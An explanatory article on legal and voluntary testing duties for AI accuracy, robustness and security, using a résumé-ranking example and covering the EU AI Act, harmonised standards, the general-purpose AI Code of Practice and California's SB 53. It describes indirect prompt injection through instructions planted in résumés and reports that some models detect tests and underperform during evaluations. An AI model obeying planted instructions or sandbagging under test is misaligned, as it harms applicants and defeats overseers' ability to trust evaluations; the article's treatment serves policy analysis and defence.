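# Testing duties for AI accuracy, robustness and security, and whether tests before release catch later failures

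## What it means for a test to catch a failure

AI testing duties are developers' obligations or commitments to test their AI systems before release and keep assessing them afterwards. They come from laws, technical standards and companies' voluntary promises. A typical legal example is Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers "high-risk" systems, including hiring software and some medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Duties to test before release rest on the assumption that the tests find failures that would otherwise turn up in use. Whether they do is an empirical question, and the answer depends a good deal on what counts as a failure and what counts as finding one.

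### Accuracy, robustness and security

For example, an AI system might rank job applicants. An employer supplies a job description and résumés, the system scores each résumé, and a recruiter reads them starting with the highest score.

Accuracy is how often a system's outputs are correct, by a stated metric and on a stated population. The ranker fails on accuracy when it puts a weaker candidate above a stronger one. Measuring this requires knowing which candidate is stronger, and nobody fully knows that in real hiring, because employers never see how the people they rejected would have done the job. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) avoids this problem by using 102 invented candidates for 17 occupations, some qualified, some borderline and some underqualified. Several small, openly available language models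 scored each résumé separately. The best of them, Llama-3.1-8B, gave the stronger candidate the higher score in 78.1% of pairs. Larger current models may well do better, so this figure illustrates the measurement and is not an estimate for products on the market.

Robustness is how well performance holds up under unintended errors, faults and changed conditions. Chen and Xiao also rewrote each résumé in four ways that left the qualifications alone: they padded it with redundant summary, turned bullet points into paragraphs, polished the prose, and scrambled the layout as a bad document converter might. After these changes, the same Llama model reversed 29.6% of its decisions about which of two candidates ranked higher. A reversal can correct a wrong decision, but an applicant whose rank depends on a file converter still has a fair complaint. A system can also be robust but inaccurate. Two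 simple keyword-matching programs reversed only about 4% and 5% of decisions (the rewrites kept most of the keywords), but they scored the stronger candidate higher in fewer than half of the pairs.

Security is resistance to people who deliberately try to change a system's behaviour or extract its data. A job applicant can plant a sentence in a résumé that instructs the AI to shortlist them. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested this on four language models in *Can AI Judge You?*, an audit using 210 résumés and 14 job roles. Without safeguards, the planted instructions succeeded about 96% of the time. When the researchers marked off the résumé text from the system's own instructions and specified who held which permissions, the rate fell below 6%. Permissions matter because the same request can be legitimate or hostile depending on who makes it. A human-resources administrator may have the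 right to waive a required qualification when an ordinary recruiter does not, so a ranker that refused both of them would also be faulty.

Frameworks distinguish accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in different ways. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) read the AI Act as using robustness for unintentional causes of failure and cybersecurity for intentional ones, and note that it does not define accuracy. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes a wider view of robustness in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a voluntary risk-management framework now under revision. NIST extends the term to uses that nobody anticipated at the start, and says that accuracy and robustness can be in tension.

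### Where tests fit in the life of a system

The company that develops the ranker and puts it on the market is its provider, and the employer that uses it is its deployer. Both can run tests, and so can outsiders. NIST's *Appendix A*, a list of who does what over the life of an AI system, includes testing at every stage: checks on assumptions during design, validation of the model during development, validation of the whole system at deployment, and monitoring, retesting and incident tracking in operation. For the applicant ranker, the tests at each stage are roughly as follows.

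| Stage | What happens | Tests that can take place |
|---|---|---|
| Design and data | The provider defines the task and gathers past applications | Checks that the data resemble the applicants whom employers expect |
| Model development | Developers train or adapt a language model | Scoring of résumés that the developers held back from training |
| System integration | Developers add prompts, file converters, permissions and a screen for recruiters | Trials of the whole product, including altered résumés and deliberate attacks |
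| Release decision | Managers weigh the results, then release, restrict or delay | Outside review, or a pilot with a few recruiters |
| Use | Recruiters act on the rankings | Monitoring, incident reports and spot checks of recent rankings |
| Update | The provider changes the model, or the employer changes the settings | A repeat of the earlier tests on the new version |

Pre-deployment testing is all testing done before anyone sells, releases or uses the system, which covers the first four rows. A pilot is a borderline case, because if its rankings affect real applicants, the system is already in use. NIST's *Audience* (2023) says that, as a best practice, the people who verify a model should not be the people who built it.

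Tests of a model and tests of a system measure different things. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research that over 100 experts helped to prepare, gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, which combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications. In the hiring audit, the drop from 96% to below 6% came from changes to the system around the models. Roy and colleagues therefore treat readiness for use as a property of the configured system, including its prompts and permissions. They also found that when a model had to choose between two résumés, their order affected the choice. A provider might never see this fault if its product scores résumés one at a time.

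The provider usually tests the model and some version of the system, but may know little about the deployer's version. Developers often lack information about how customers will use their software, according to NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), and customers may not realise that their own use carries risks the developer never considered.

### Detecting a failure and predicting its frequency

A test can catch a failure by discovering that it exists or by correctly estimating how often it will occur. If a single résumé with a planted instruction rises to the top of the list, that is enough to prove that the weakness exists. But NIST defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the severity of its consequences, so an employer deciding whether to buy the ranker also needs to know the probability.

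The 96% figure is the success rate among résumés that contain an attack, so the employer's exposure also depends on how many applicants attempt one. If 10 of 10,000 applications carry a planted instruction, an unprotected ranker would follow about 10. If 1,000 carry one, it would follow about 960. A laboratory test cannot establish how many applicants will attempt an attack, and the number may grow once they hear that the trick works. The 29.6% reversal rate has a similar limitation because it comes from a fixed mixture of four kinds of rewriting, and real applicants will produce a different mixture.

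A test can also predict the overall error rate correctly and still miss a failure. For example, a résumé ranker might misorder 5% of pairs in a large trial and then 5% in use. The trial's prediction was right, but if nearly all of those errors affect people whose résumés went through one faulty converter, the average won't show the failure that needed fixing. The usual remedy is to break accuracy results down by segment of the data, which NIST mentions as an option, but this only helps if the testers choose the segment where the errors are concentrated.

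### Why failures follow passed tests

The simplest reason a failure goes uncaught is that nobody tested the case. A provider that tries its ranker only on English-language résumés has no evidence about how it handles French ones. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which general-purpose models' safeguards against harmful requests failed when the request was in a language uncommon in the training data, and other research in which putting the request in the past tense was enough. A tester who had thought of either trick could have tried it in an afternoon.

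Other cases fall within the test's intended scope but are too rare to appear in the sample. A fault that affects one résumé in 5,000 will probably not show up in a test of 500 résumés, but an employer with 100,000 applications would encounter it about 20 times.

Conditions of use may also differ from conditions in the test, which researchers call distribution shift. NIST's guidance is that test sets should represent expected use, but expected use is a forecast. It can be wrong if, for example, applicants take up AI writing tools or a job site changes its export format. Which changes occur can matter a lot. In Chen and Xiao's breakdown of one model's results, which they offer only as an illustration, scrambled layout reversed 47.2% of decisions, AI-style polish 40.4% and padding 25.2%. The system itself can also cause shifts. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) point out in *Towards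 Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that people adapt their behaviour to a system's outputs. Applicants who learn what the ranker scores highly will write more of it.

The system may also change after the test. If the provider swaps in a newer model or an engineer edits a prompt, the old results no longer describe the product. Small edits can have large effects. Llama-3.1-8B ranked the stronger candidate higher in 62.2% of pairs when Chen and Xiao gave it plain text, and in 78.1% when they used the message format its developers had trained it to use. An engineer who switched from that format to plain text would lower the score by about 16 percentage points without changing the model.

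A test can also miss a failure because the test itself changes the system's behaviour. The classic case from outside AI is Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software recognised emissions tests and cut pollution during them. Vadlamani and colleagues cite the scandal as a warning about benchmarks. Language models can change their behaviour under test without any engineer having planned it. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish test settings from real use more often, an ability known as evaluation awareness, and that some have underperformed during evaluations in experiments. A résumé ranker built on such a model could conceivably take unusual care with two résumés that differ only in the applicant's name, because the pair looks like an audit.

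In the sixth outcome, the testers found the problem and the company released the system anyway. When such a failure reaches the news, it is easy to mistake for one of the other five. The test did detect the problem, so the failure lies in the decision to release or in the measures meant to contain the problem. An employer might reasonably accept a ranker that follows a few per cent of planted instructions if a recruiter reads every shortlisted résumé, and NIST cautions that trying to eliminate all risk can be counterproductive. But commercial pressure also encourages companies to accept known risks, and it is hard for outsiders to distinguish its influence from reasonable tolerance. According to Bengio and colleagues, no established mechanism exists for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

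### The selection problem

The record of past failures is a poor guide to how well testing works. When a provider finds a fault before release, it usually fixes the fault or shelves the product, and outsiders seldom hear of it. Bengio and colleagues note that developers know what safety problems arose during development but leave much of that information undisclosed. Lists of AI incidents therefore contain failures that tests missed and failures that companies knew about and accepted, but almost none that testing prevented.

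Incident lists can be a misleading measure of how well tests catch faults. In a hypothetical case, one provider's ranker starts with 100 faults and its tests find 95, while a rival's starts with 10 and its tests find five. If both providers fix every fault they find, each releases a product with five faults. Their incident lists may look identical, although the first provider's tests caught 95% of the faults and the rival's caught half. A long incident list could reflect poor testing, heavy use or diligent reporting.

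Stronger evidence compares a system's test results with how that same system later performed. Outside audits help somewhat, because independent researchers can publish passes as well as failures. Roy and colleagues, for example, report little or no bias linked to applicants' names in the models they tested, a result that would never appear on an incident list. But such an audit does not show what happens once an employer starts using the system.

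### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues conclude that tests of general-purpose AI before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky the AI will be in the real world. They call this the "evaluation gap" and attribute it to three limits of current methods.

Many benchmarks, the standardised tests developers use to compare models, do not measure the capability they are supposed to measure. A model can often answer a multiple-choice question correctly by using a shortcut. It may also have seen the questions during training, a problem called data contamination that most developers do not track or disclose. In either case the score is too high, and adding more questions of the same sort will not correct it.

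Even a sound benchmark score may be a poor guide to how a model behaves in use. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer and more empathetic. The altered models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the original models.

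Tests also cannot anticipate every future failure, because general-purpose systems have too many possible uses. This limit affects detection, whereas the benchmark evidence mostly concerns prediction. It matters less for a system that does one job. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a 2026 commentary on the OECD's AI policy site, recommends fitting evaluations to the type of deployment and to each organisation's role. A provider of hiring software can at least list the documents its product will receive, while a chatbot developer cannot list the requests its users will make.

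## What EU law requires of high-risk AI systems before sale

Hiring software counts as high-risk under the AI Act, so the provider of the applicant ranker will have to test it before selling it in the EU. Under a July 2026 amendment, this duty starts on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems like the ranker and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties under Article 55.

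Annex III of the Act lists the stand-alone high-risk uses in eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment, credit and policing. AI is also high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, and the law covering that product requires an outside assessment. The amendment narrowed this group. According to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a feature that only assists users or improves efficiency is not a safety component, even inside a regulated machine. The Act mostly does not apply directly to cars and aircraft, because lawmakers must first write its requirements into those sectors' own rules.

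### Thresholds set in advance

The provider's first task is a risk assessment under Article 9. The provider must identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them under both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and take measures until the remaining risk is acceptable (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act). For a system that ranks job applicants, one risk is that it places qualified people too low because their résumés went through a faulty file converter.

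Tests help the provider choose those measures. The tests must also ensure that the system performs consistently and meets the Act's other requirements. The provider may test at any point in development but must do so before sale. It must test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has defined in advance and that suit the system's purpose.

The Act does not define "probabilistic threshold", but the term most naturally means a pass mark expressed as a rate or a probability, since a system like the ranker will always make some errors. Setting the mark before the test prevents a familiar abuse, in which a developer tries many metrics and reports only the one that came out best. But the provider does not have to file its threshold with anyone beforehand. Annex IV only requires it to keep technical documentation that contains the metrics, an explanation of why they suit the system,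 and signed and dated test reports. An inspector therefore has to rely on the provider's own records to tell whether the threshold was set before the result was known.

Article 9 also requires that the remaining risk be "judged to be acceptable". It does not specify who makes this judgment, but initially the provider does.

### The test data

Under Article 10, test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also suit the groups of people on whom deployers will use the system, and take account of the place and setting of use. A provider that sells its résumé ranker to Portuguese hospitals for hiring nurses therefore needs Portuguese nurses' résumés in the test set. Under Article 42, authorities presume that a system meets the requirement about setting if the provider trained and tested it on data from the setting where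 it will be used. The rules on test data apply even to a provider that writes its scoring rules by hand instead of training a model.

The provider must also look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. To test whether the ranker marks down applicants of a particular ethnic origin, the provider needs data on their ethnic origin, which EU data protection law generally forbids companies to process. The AI Act makes an exception where the processing is strictly necessary and synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough. The provider must delete the data once it has corrected the bias. The 2026 amendment extended the exception to deployers, so an employer may now run such a check on its own applicants.

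### An "appropriate level"

The tests are supposed to check whether the system reaches the "appropriate" level that Article 15 requires, but the article sets no figure for it. It directs the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, which would help providers measure performance but would not set the level they must reach. The article gives no figure because it covers uses as different as exam marking, credit scoring and border control, and one pass mark could hardly fit them all.

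The robustness requirement is that a system be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, both within the system and in its surroundings. If a system keeps learning after release, its provider must also deal with feedback loops, in which biased outputs return as inputs. The ranker would have such a loop if it learned from recruiters' choices, because recruiters mostly choose from the top of the list it gives them.

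For cybersecurity, the article lists attacks that a provider's defences should address where appropriate. In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with the training data, for instance by planting fake records of successful hires. In model poisoning, the attacker tampers with a pre-trained component that the provider takes from elsewhere. Adversarial examples are inputs designed to make the model err, and confidentiality attacks extract information, such as the details of earlier applicants. The list ends with "model flaws", which the Act does not define. An instruction planted in a résumé fits the description of an adversarial example, although the article does not name this kind of attack.

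The provider must declare the system's accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Article 13 also requires the instructions to state the levels of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and the deployer can expect, along with known circumstances that may alter them. When appropriate, the instructions must also give performance for specific groups of people. A declared level is in effect a forecast, and an employer using the system can compare it with what happens in use to help judge whether testing predicts how often failures occur.

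### A declared metric for the applicant ranker

Suppose a panel of recruiters decides which candidate in each pair is stronger, and the provider's metric is the share of pairs in which the ranker scores that candidate higher. Before the test, the provider writes down that the ranker passes if the results show, with 95% confidence, that it orders at least 85% of pairs correctly. The ranker then gets 880 of 1,000 pairs right, or 88%. For a sample of that size, the lower confidence limit is about 86%, so the ranker passes. If it had got 88 of 100 pairs right, its score would have been the same, but the lower limit would have been about 82% and it would have failed.

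The provider might then declare in the instructions that the ranker orders 88% of pairs correctly on English-language résumés for nursing and clerical posts, that changing the file format reverses 4% of its decisions, and that it follows 3% of planted instructions. The provider should also warn that it has not tested the ranker on résumés in other languages.

Each of these figures depends on choices that the law leaves to the provider. Suppose half of the 1,000 test pairs compare a qualified candidate with an unqualified one, and the ranker orders 97% of those correctly. The other half compare a qualified candidate with a borderline one, and it orders 79% of those correctly. The average is 88%. If the provider had made 90% of the test easy pairs, the same ranker would have scored about 95%. The provider also chooses the 85% threshold and whether to count every wrong ordering equally, even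 though one error may move an applicant down a single place and another may lose them the job.

A regulator can object that a metric or threshold does not suit the system's purpose. It would have to base the objection on how employers use the ranker, because the Act sets no numerical standard.

### Who checks

Article 17 requires the provider to run a quality management system, a set of written procedures that cover, among other things, the tests it will carry out before, during and after development and how often it will repeat them. Before sale, the system must go through a conformity assessment, and Article 43 determines who carries it out. After sale, Articles 72 and 73 require the provider to monitor the system and report serious incidents.

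| System | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Annex III systems other than biometrics, including hiring software | The provider |
| Biometric systems, where the provider has fully applied harmonised standards | The provider or an outside body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometric systems, where standards are missing or the provider has applied them only in part | An outside body |
| AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own law prescribes, often an outside body |

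The ranker's provider therefore assesses itself. Following Annex VI, it checks its quality management system against Article 17, examines its technical documentation, and confirms that its development process matches that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark. No outsider has to see a test result before the first sale. The provider chooses the metric and the pass mark, and also decides whether the system has passed. NIST recommends separating testers from developers, but the Act does not require it.

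Annex VII of the Act lets outside assessors, called notified bodies, examine the training and test data, demand further tests from the provider, and run their own tests if the provider's do not satisfy them. For biometric systems that police or immigration authorities will use, a public market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

Some of these duties may not apply to providers of AI in regulated products. The amended Act allows the Commission to limit individual requirements where a product law already gives equal or better protection, and the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases.

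A later change to the system requires a new assessment if the provider did not plan for the change in the original assessment and the change affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. How specific the plan must be is debatable. For example, a provider might state in its first assessment that it will replace the underlying language model every six months, but it cannot know how a future model will score résumés.

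### Trials on real applicants

Laboratory tests cannot show how recruiters will use a ranked list of candidates. Article 9 allows providers to add tests in real-world conditions, and Article 60 sets the terms. The provider must submit a plan to the market surveillance authority for approval. If the authority does not respond within 30 days, the provider can usually treat the plan as approved. The provider must also register the trial, which may last up to six months and be extended once for another six. Participants must generally give informed consent, and someone must be able to reverse or disregard the system's outputs.

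The original Article 60 covered trials of Annex III systems. Niestadt (2026) reported in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, that the Commission wanted to widen this scope. The amended Act contains a new Article 60a for sectors such as cars and aircraft.

A hiring trial would struggle to meet these terms. Applicants who consent may differ from those who refuse, which would skew the sample. And once an employer has given the job to someone else, it cannot easily reverse a rejection. A workable trial could let recruiters choose without the ranker while it scores the same applicants in the background, then compare the two lists. No applicant would lose a job because of a faulty score, but the trial would not show whether recruiters would have caught the ranker's mistakes or followed them.

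### Other routes to cybersecurity compliance

A provider can satisfy the cybersecurity part of Article 15 through other EU laws. Under Article 42, a system certified under a scheme from the EU's 2019 Cybersecurity Act is presumed to comply if the Official Journal has published the scheme's reference. The presumption covers only what the certificate covers, so a certificate for encryption and access control would not help with poisoned training data.

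The Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 covers hardware and software products that connect to a device or network. A high-risk AI system within its scope counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if the product and the manufacturer's handling of vulnerabilities meet that law's requirements, and if the declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 demands. Without that last condition, an ordinary software security check could replace tests for AI-specific attacks. This route, which does not cover accuracy or robustness, is still being developed. The first standard to support the law was published only on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

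### Where the standards stand

The Commission is relying on harmonised standards to turn the Act's general wording into technical specifications. Providers don't have to follow these standards. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that if they follow one cited in the Official Journal, the burden is on the authorities to prove that the product does not conform. In May 2023, the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* timeline records that the two bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended deadline of August 2025.

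As of October 2026, only one of these standards was finished and cited. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard on quality management systems in July, and the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert lists 14 October as the date it took effect as a harmonised standard. EN 18286 covers the provider's organisation and procedures, so a company can follow it and still sell an inaccurate ranker if it has a proper process for deciding whether the ranker is accurate enough.

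The draft risk management standard, prEN 18228, went out for comment in May 2026 (the letters "pr" mark a draft). CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) has a chapter on testing, with headings for test plans, real-world trials, monitoring and reporting. A test plan must set out in writing the objectives, the means of achieving them and a schedule, and the provider must keep it in the risk management file. This would make it easier to verify that the provider set a threshold before it had the results. The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but expressly states that it does not specify acceptable levels, so the ranker's provider would still need its own reasons for choosing 85%.

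The cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, has more on test methods. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) has separate headings for poisoning resistance tests, adversarial tests, confidentiality tests, tests for exploitation of the model or algorithm, and red-team exercises. Other headings cover the events in a system's life that trigger testing and the criteria for passing. Another covers assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, which can change a result considerably. An applicant who has read the ranker's prompt can plant a more effective instruction than one who is guessing, so a 3% success rate means little unless the provider states which of the two it simulated. The draft uses the usual technical name for the résumé trick, indirect prompt injection, which is an attack that hides instructions in data the system later processes.

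The cybersecurity draft also lets a provider substitute another measure for a technique that is not reasonably attainable, if the provider justifies the substitution in its documentation. Some flexibility is sensible because attacks and defences change quickly. But for the ranker, the provider would again assess its own justification.

The draft on accuracy and robustness is harder to trace because its number has changed. ISS, the Serbian standards institute, lists it as prEN 18229-2, with a comment period that closed on 6 January 2026. The *AI trustworthiness framework* project page from DIN, the German institute, still shows that number and title, but its abstract now describes a standard on transparency. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* entry puts accuracy in a separate part, prEN 18229-4. According to the abstract, the standard will provide terminology, requirements and guidance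 for AI systems in any sector. With such a broad scope, it is more likely to explain how providers should choose and report a metric than to set a minimum score.

CEN and CENELEC have shortened their procedure to make up time. They skip the final formal vote on a standard if the earlier enquiry among national members and stakeholders comes out in favour, which CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls an exceptional and temporary measure. Comments from that enquiry then wait for the next edition. A weakness that a commenter spotted in a test method could therefore remain in the first edition, although the Commission reviews each standard before citing it. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman called for more openness about how these standards are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development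 of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

The timetable remains tight. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* page lists 30 May 2027 as the publication date for the part on logging, six months before the duties begin. EN 18286 took about three months to go from adoption to legal effect.

### The postponement and its critics

Under the original Act, the duties would have started on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and a year later for AI in regulated products. The amending regulation, dated 8 July 2026, delayed them by sixteen months for stand-alone systems and twelve months for AI in products. According to the law firm Cooley, it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first duties were due to start. According to its recitals, the delay was due to late standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities and conformity assessment, which together made compliance more burdensome than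 lawmakers had expected.

The Commission had first proposed that the duties for stand-alone systems start six months after it confirmed that standards or other compliance tools were available, and no later than 2 December 2027. Niestadt reports that SMEunited, which represents small businesses, wanted the link to standards because its members need them and official guidance before the rules apply. Two telecommunications associations asked for a full year after the standards were in place. CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, preferred fixed dates and proposed the two that became law.

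The consumer organisation BEUC objected to the delay, and other non-governmental groups disputed that the timetable needed revising. Another complaint was that the Commission carried out no separate impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical. The Commission estimated that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million, but there is no estimate of harm to compare with those savings, such as the harm to job applicants from sixteen more months of hiring software without mandatory tests.

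The case for waiting for harmonised standards is strongest for biometric systems, where a provider without them must use an outside assessor, and for small firms that cannot develop their own test methods. It is weaker for the basic duty to test, because a provider can choose a metric, set a threshold, run the test and report the result in its instructions without any standard. The draft risk management standard would also leave the acceptable level to the provider.

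The new dates also determine which systems are exempt. Modulos, a vendor of compliance software, points out that high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company that starts selling its ranker to private employers in November 2027 and then keeps the design unchanged may never have to test it under Article 9.

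## Testing duties for developers of the most capable models

Companies that sell résumé rankers often build them on another company's language model. The seller is responsible for how the ranker treats applicants. If the underlying model is among the most capable, its developer has separate duties, because such a model can cause harm unrelated to hiring, such as helping a criminal break into a hospital's network. EU law requires these developers to test for such dangers. California requires them to publish how they test, and the US federal government tests some models itself when developers agree.

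### Article 55 and its code of practice

Article 55 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art protocols and tools, and must carry out and document adversarial testing, in which people or programs try to make the model fail. The provider must also reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from intruders.

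The article does not specify a particular test. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues give the detail in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which providers can choose to sign to show how they comply. Following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance.

The Code's Safety and Security chapter lists four risks that signatories must always assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, such as threats to fundamental rights. Everyday accuracy is not among the four, so a model could do well on all the evaluations for these risks and still rank nurses' résumés badly. The ranker's provider would be responsible for finding that out.

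Before release, the developer must decide whether each risk is acceptable, using criteria it has written itself. These criteria are normally tiers of capability, which must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. If a risk is unacceptable, the developer must reduce it before releasing the model.

The developer therefore sets its own pass mark, as the ranker's provider does, but it must send a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report must include the relevant results, the test methods, the developer's reasons for going ahead, and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random choice stops the developer from picking flattering examples, but five is very few. If one output in 20 shows a fault, five samples will contain no example of it about 77% of the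 time, though the Office can ask for more.

The decision must also include a safety margin. In setting it, the developer has to consider, among other factors, the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A developer whose earlier tests underestimated what its models could do should set a wider margin next time. The Code gives no formula for adjusting the margin, and a developer can apply the provision only if it has compared its past assessments with what happened.

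### Three standards for a sound evaluation

Appendix 3 of the chapter requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Suppose a developer tests its model on 50 simulated computer networks, and the model breaks into 20 of them, or 40%.

Internal validity concerns whether 40% is an accurate result for this test. The Code's glossary suggests ways to show internal validity, including large samples, checks that the test material was not in the training data, repeat runs under varied conditions, and close reading of what the model did. Fifty networks is a small sample, so even if they are a fair selection of similar networks, the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 54%.

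External validity is how far the result holds outside the test. Real networks may have alarms and staff who respond to them, which the simulated ones may lack. Under the Code, a developer may demonstrate external validity by documenting the test environment, how it differs from the real world and how varied it is. This requirement is modest, because recording that the simulation had no defenders does not show how much defenders would have lowered the 40%. To learn that, the developer would have to add defenders to the simulation or compare its results with real attacks.

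An evaluation is reproducible if other people can repeat it with the same data, code and conditions and get consistent results. A developer can show that a test is reproducible by having a third party rerun it, or by securely giving the AI Office the materials. The second option suits tests about weapons, where publishing the questions could be dangerous.

Signatories must also include open-ended testing, in which evaluators explore the model without a fixed list of tasks and look for unexpected behaviour. This can reveal new kinds of failure, but it gives no reliable estimate of how often they will occur, because evaluators choose each test based on the last result.

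### Elicitation and tests of safeguards

A model's score depends heavily on how hard testers try to bring out everything it can do, which is called elicitation. If they give it one attempt at each task and no software tools, they may conclude that it cannot do something a more patient attacker could get it to do. To elicit more, testers may give the model more computing time, better instructions and tools, or further training on the task.

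An attacker can raise the chance of success just by trying repeatedly. If a model breaks into a certain network on 10% of attempts, and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries ten times has about a 65% chance of getting in. A developer that reported only the 10% figure would greatly understate the danger from a persistent attacker.

The Code sets two minimum standards for elicitation. The first is to match the skills of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario being assessed. A test for amateur hackers can therefore stop earlier than a test for a professional criminal group, so the developer's choice of scenario partly determines the result. The second is to match expected use, including the tools the developer plans to connect to the model and those customers are known to connect to similar models. A developer that tests a model without tools and then sells it with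 web access and the ability to run code would not meet this standard.

Developers must also reduce the chance that a model deliberately underperforms, for example because it detects that it is being tested. It is hard to verify that they have done so, because a model that successfully hides an ability gets the same score as one that lacks it.

Safeguards, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests or filtering its outputs, need their own tests. Developers must examine whether the safeguards work as planned, whether anyone has bypassed them, and how likely they are to become less effective. The tests must include attacks such as jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. The more the decision to release a model relies on its safeguards, the more extensive the tests must be. For example, a weak filter matters little if the model is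 unable to plan a cyberattack, but the developer must test the filter thoroughly if the model is able to and only the filter prevents it.

### Time, access and outside evaluators

An evaluation team needs suitable expertise, computing power and access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate. It also needs engineers to check whether a low score comes from a software bug or a refusal rather than a lack of ability. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate testing period for most risks and methods. This figure is indicative, so a developer could justify a shorter period for a familiar test or need a longer one for a new method.

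Signatories must normally have outside evaluators test the model as well. These evaluators must not depend on the developer for money, operations or management, and the developer must not store or analyse their test inputs and outputs without permission. This reduces the risk that the developer will train its next model on the evaluators' questions.

Under one of two exemptions, a developer does not need outside evaluators for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, an existing reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences, and the developer must know of no other reason to expect materially greater risk. A new flagship model usually outscores its predecessors, so the exemption should mainly benefit smaller and cheaper models. One weakness is that the reference model may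 have been on the market before the Code was published in 2025, in which case it need not have gone through the Code's full assessment.

The second exemption applies when a developer searches early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, but fails to appoint any. The developer can then go ahead without them if it accounts for the added uncertainty when judging the risk. This is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but it gives developers little reason to make the work attractive. The Code's only safeguard against this is the requirement for a genuine early search, and the AI Office would have to judge whether the search was genuine.

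### Enforcement by the AI Office

The duties in Article 55 began in August 2025, but the AI Office gained the power to enforce them only on 2 August 2026. Under the Act, the Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

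The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler describes supervision before August as very cooperative and reads the requests as a sign that the Office now expects providers to have their documents ready. The Office has also opened a whistleblower channel and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and evaluation.

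The Office can use written requests to check whether a developer has carried out and documented its tests, but such requests are less useful for discovering that a test was too easy or that the testers gave up too soon. To find those problems, the Office needs staff or contractors who can rerun the evaluation with better elicitation, and it has to compete with the developers for people with those skills.

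### Disclosure laws in US states

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, decide whether to release a model and use outside evaluators. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part.

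SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework, so any test it promises there becomes a legal obligation, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law does not prescribe a test or require an outside audit. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose their evidence, while government bodies check their claims. This spares lawmakers from specifying a test method that may be out of date within a year, but it also lets a developer lower its legal exposure by promising less. Publishing the framework discourages this only if customers, journalists or officials can recognise a weak one and are willing to challenge it.

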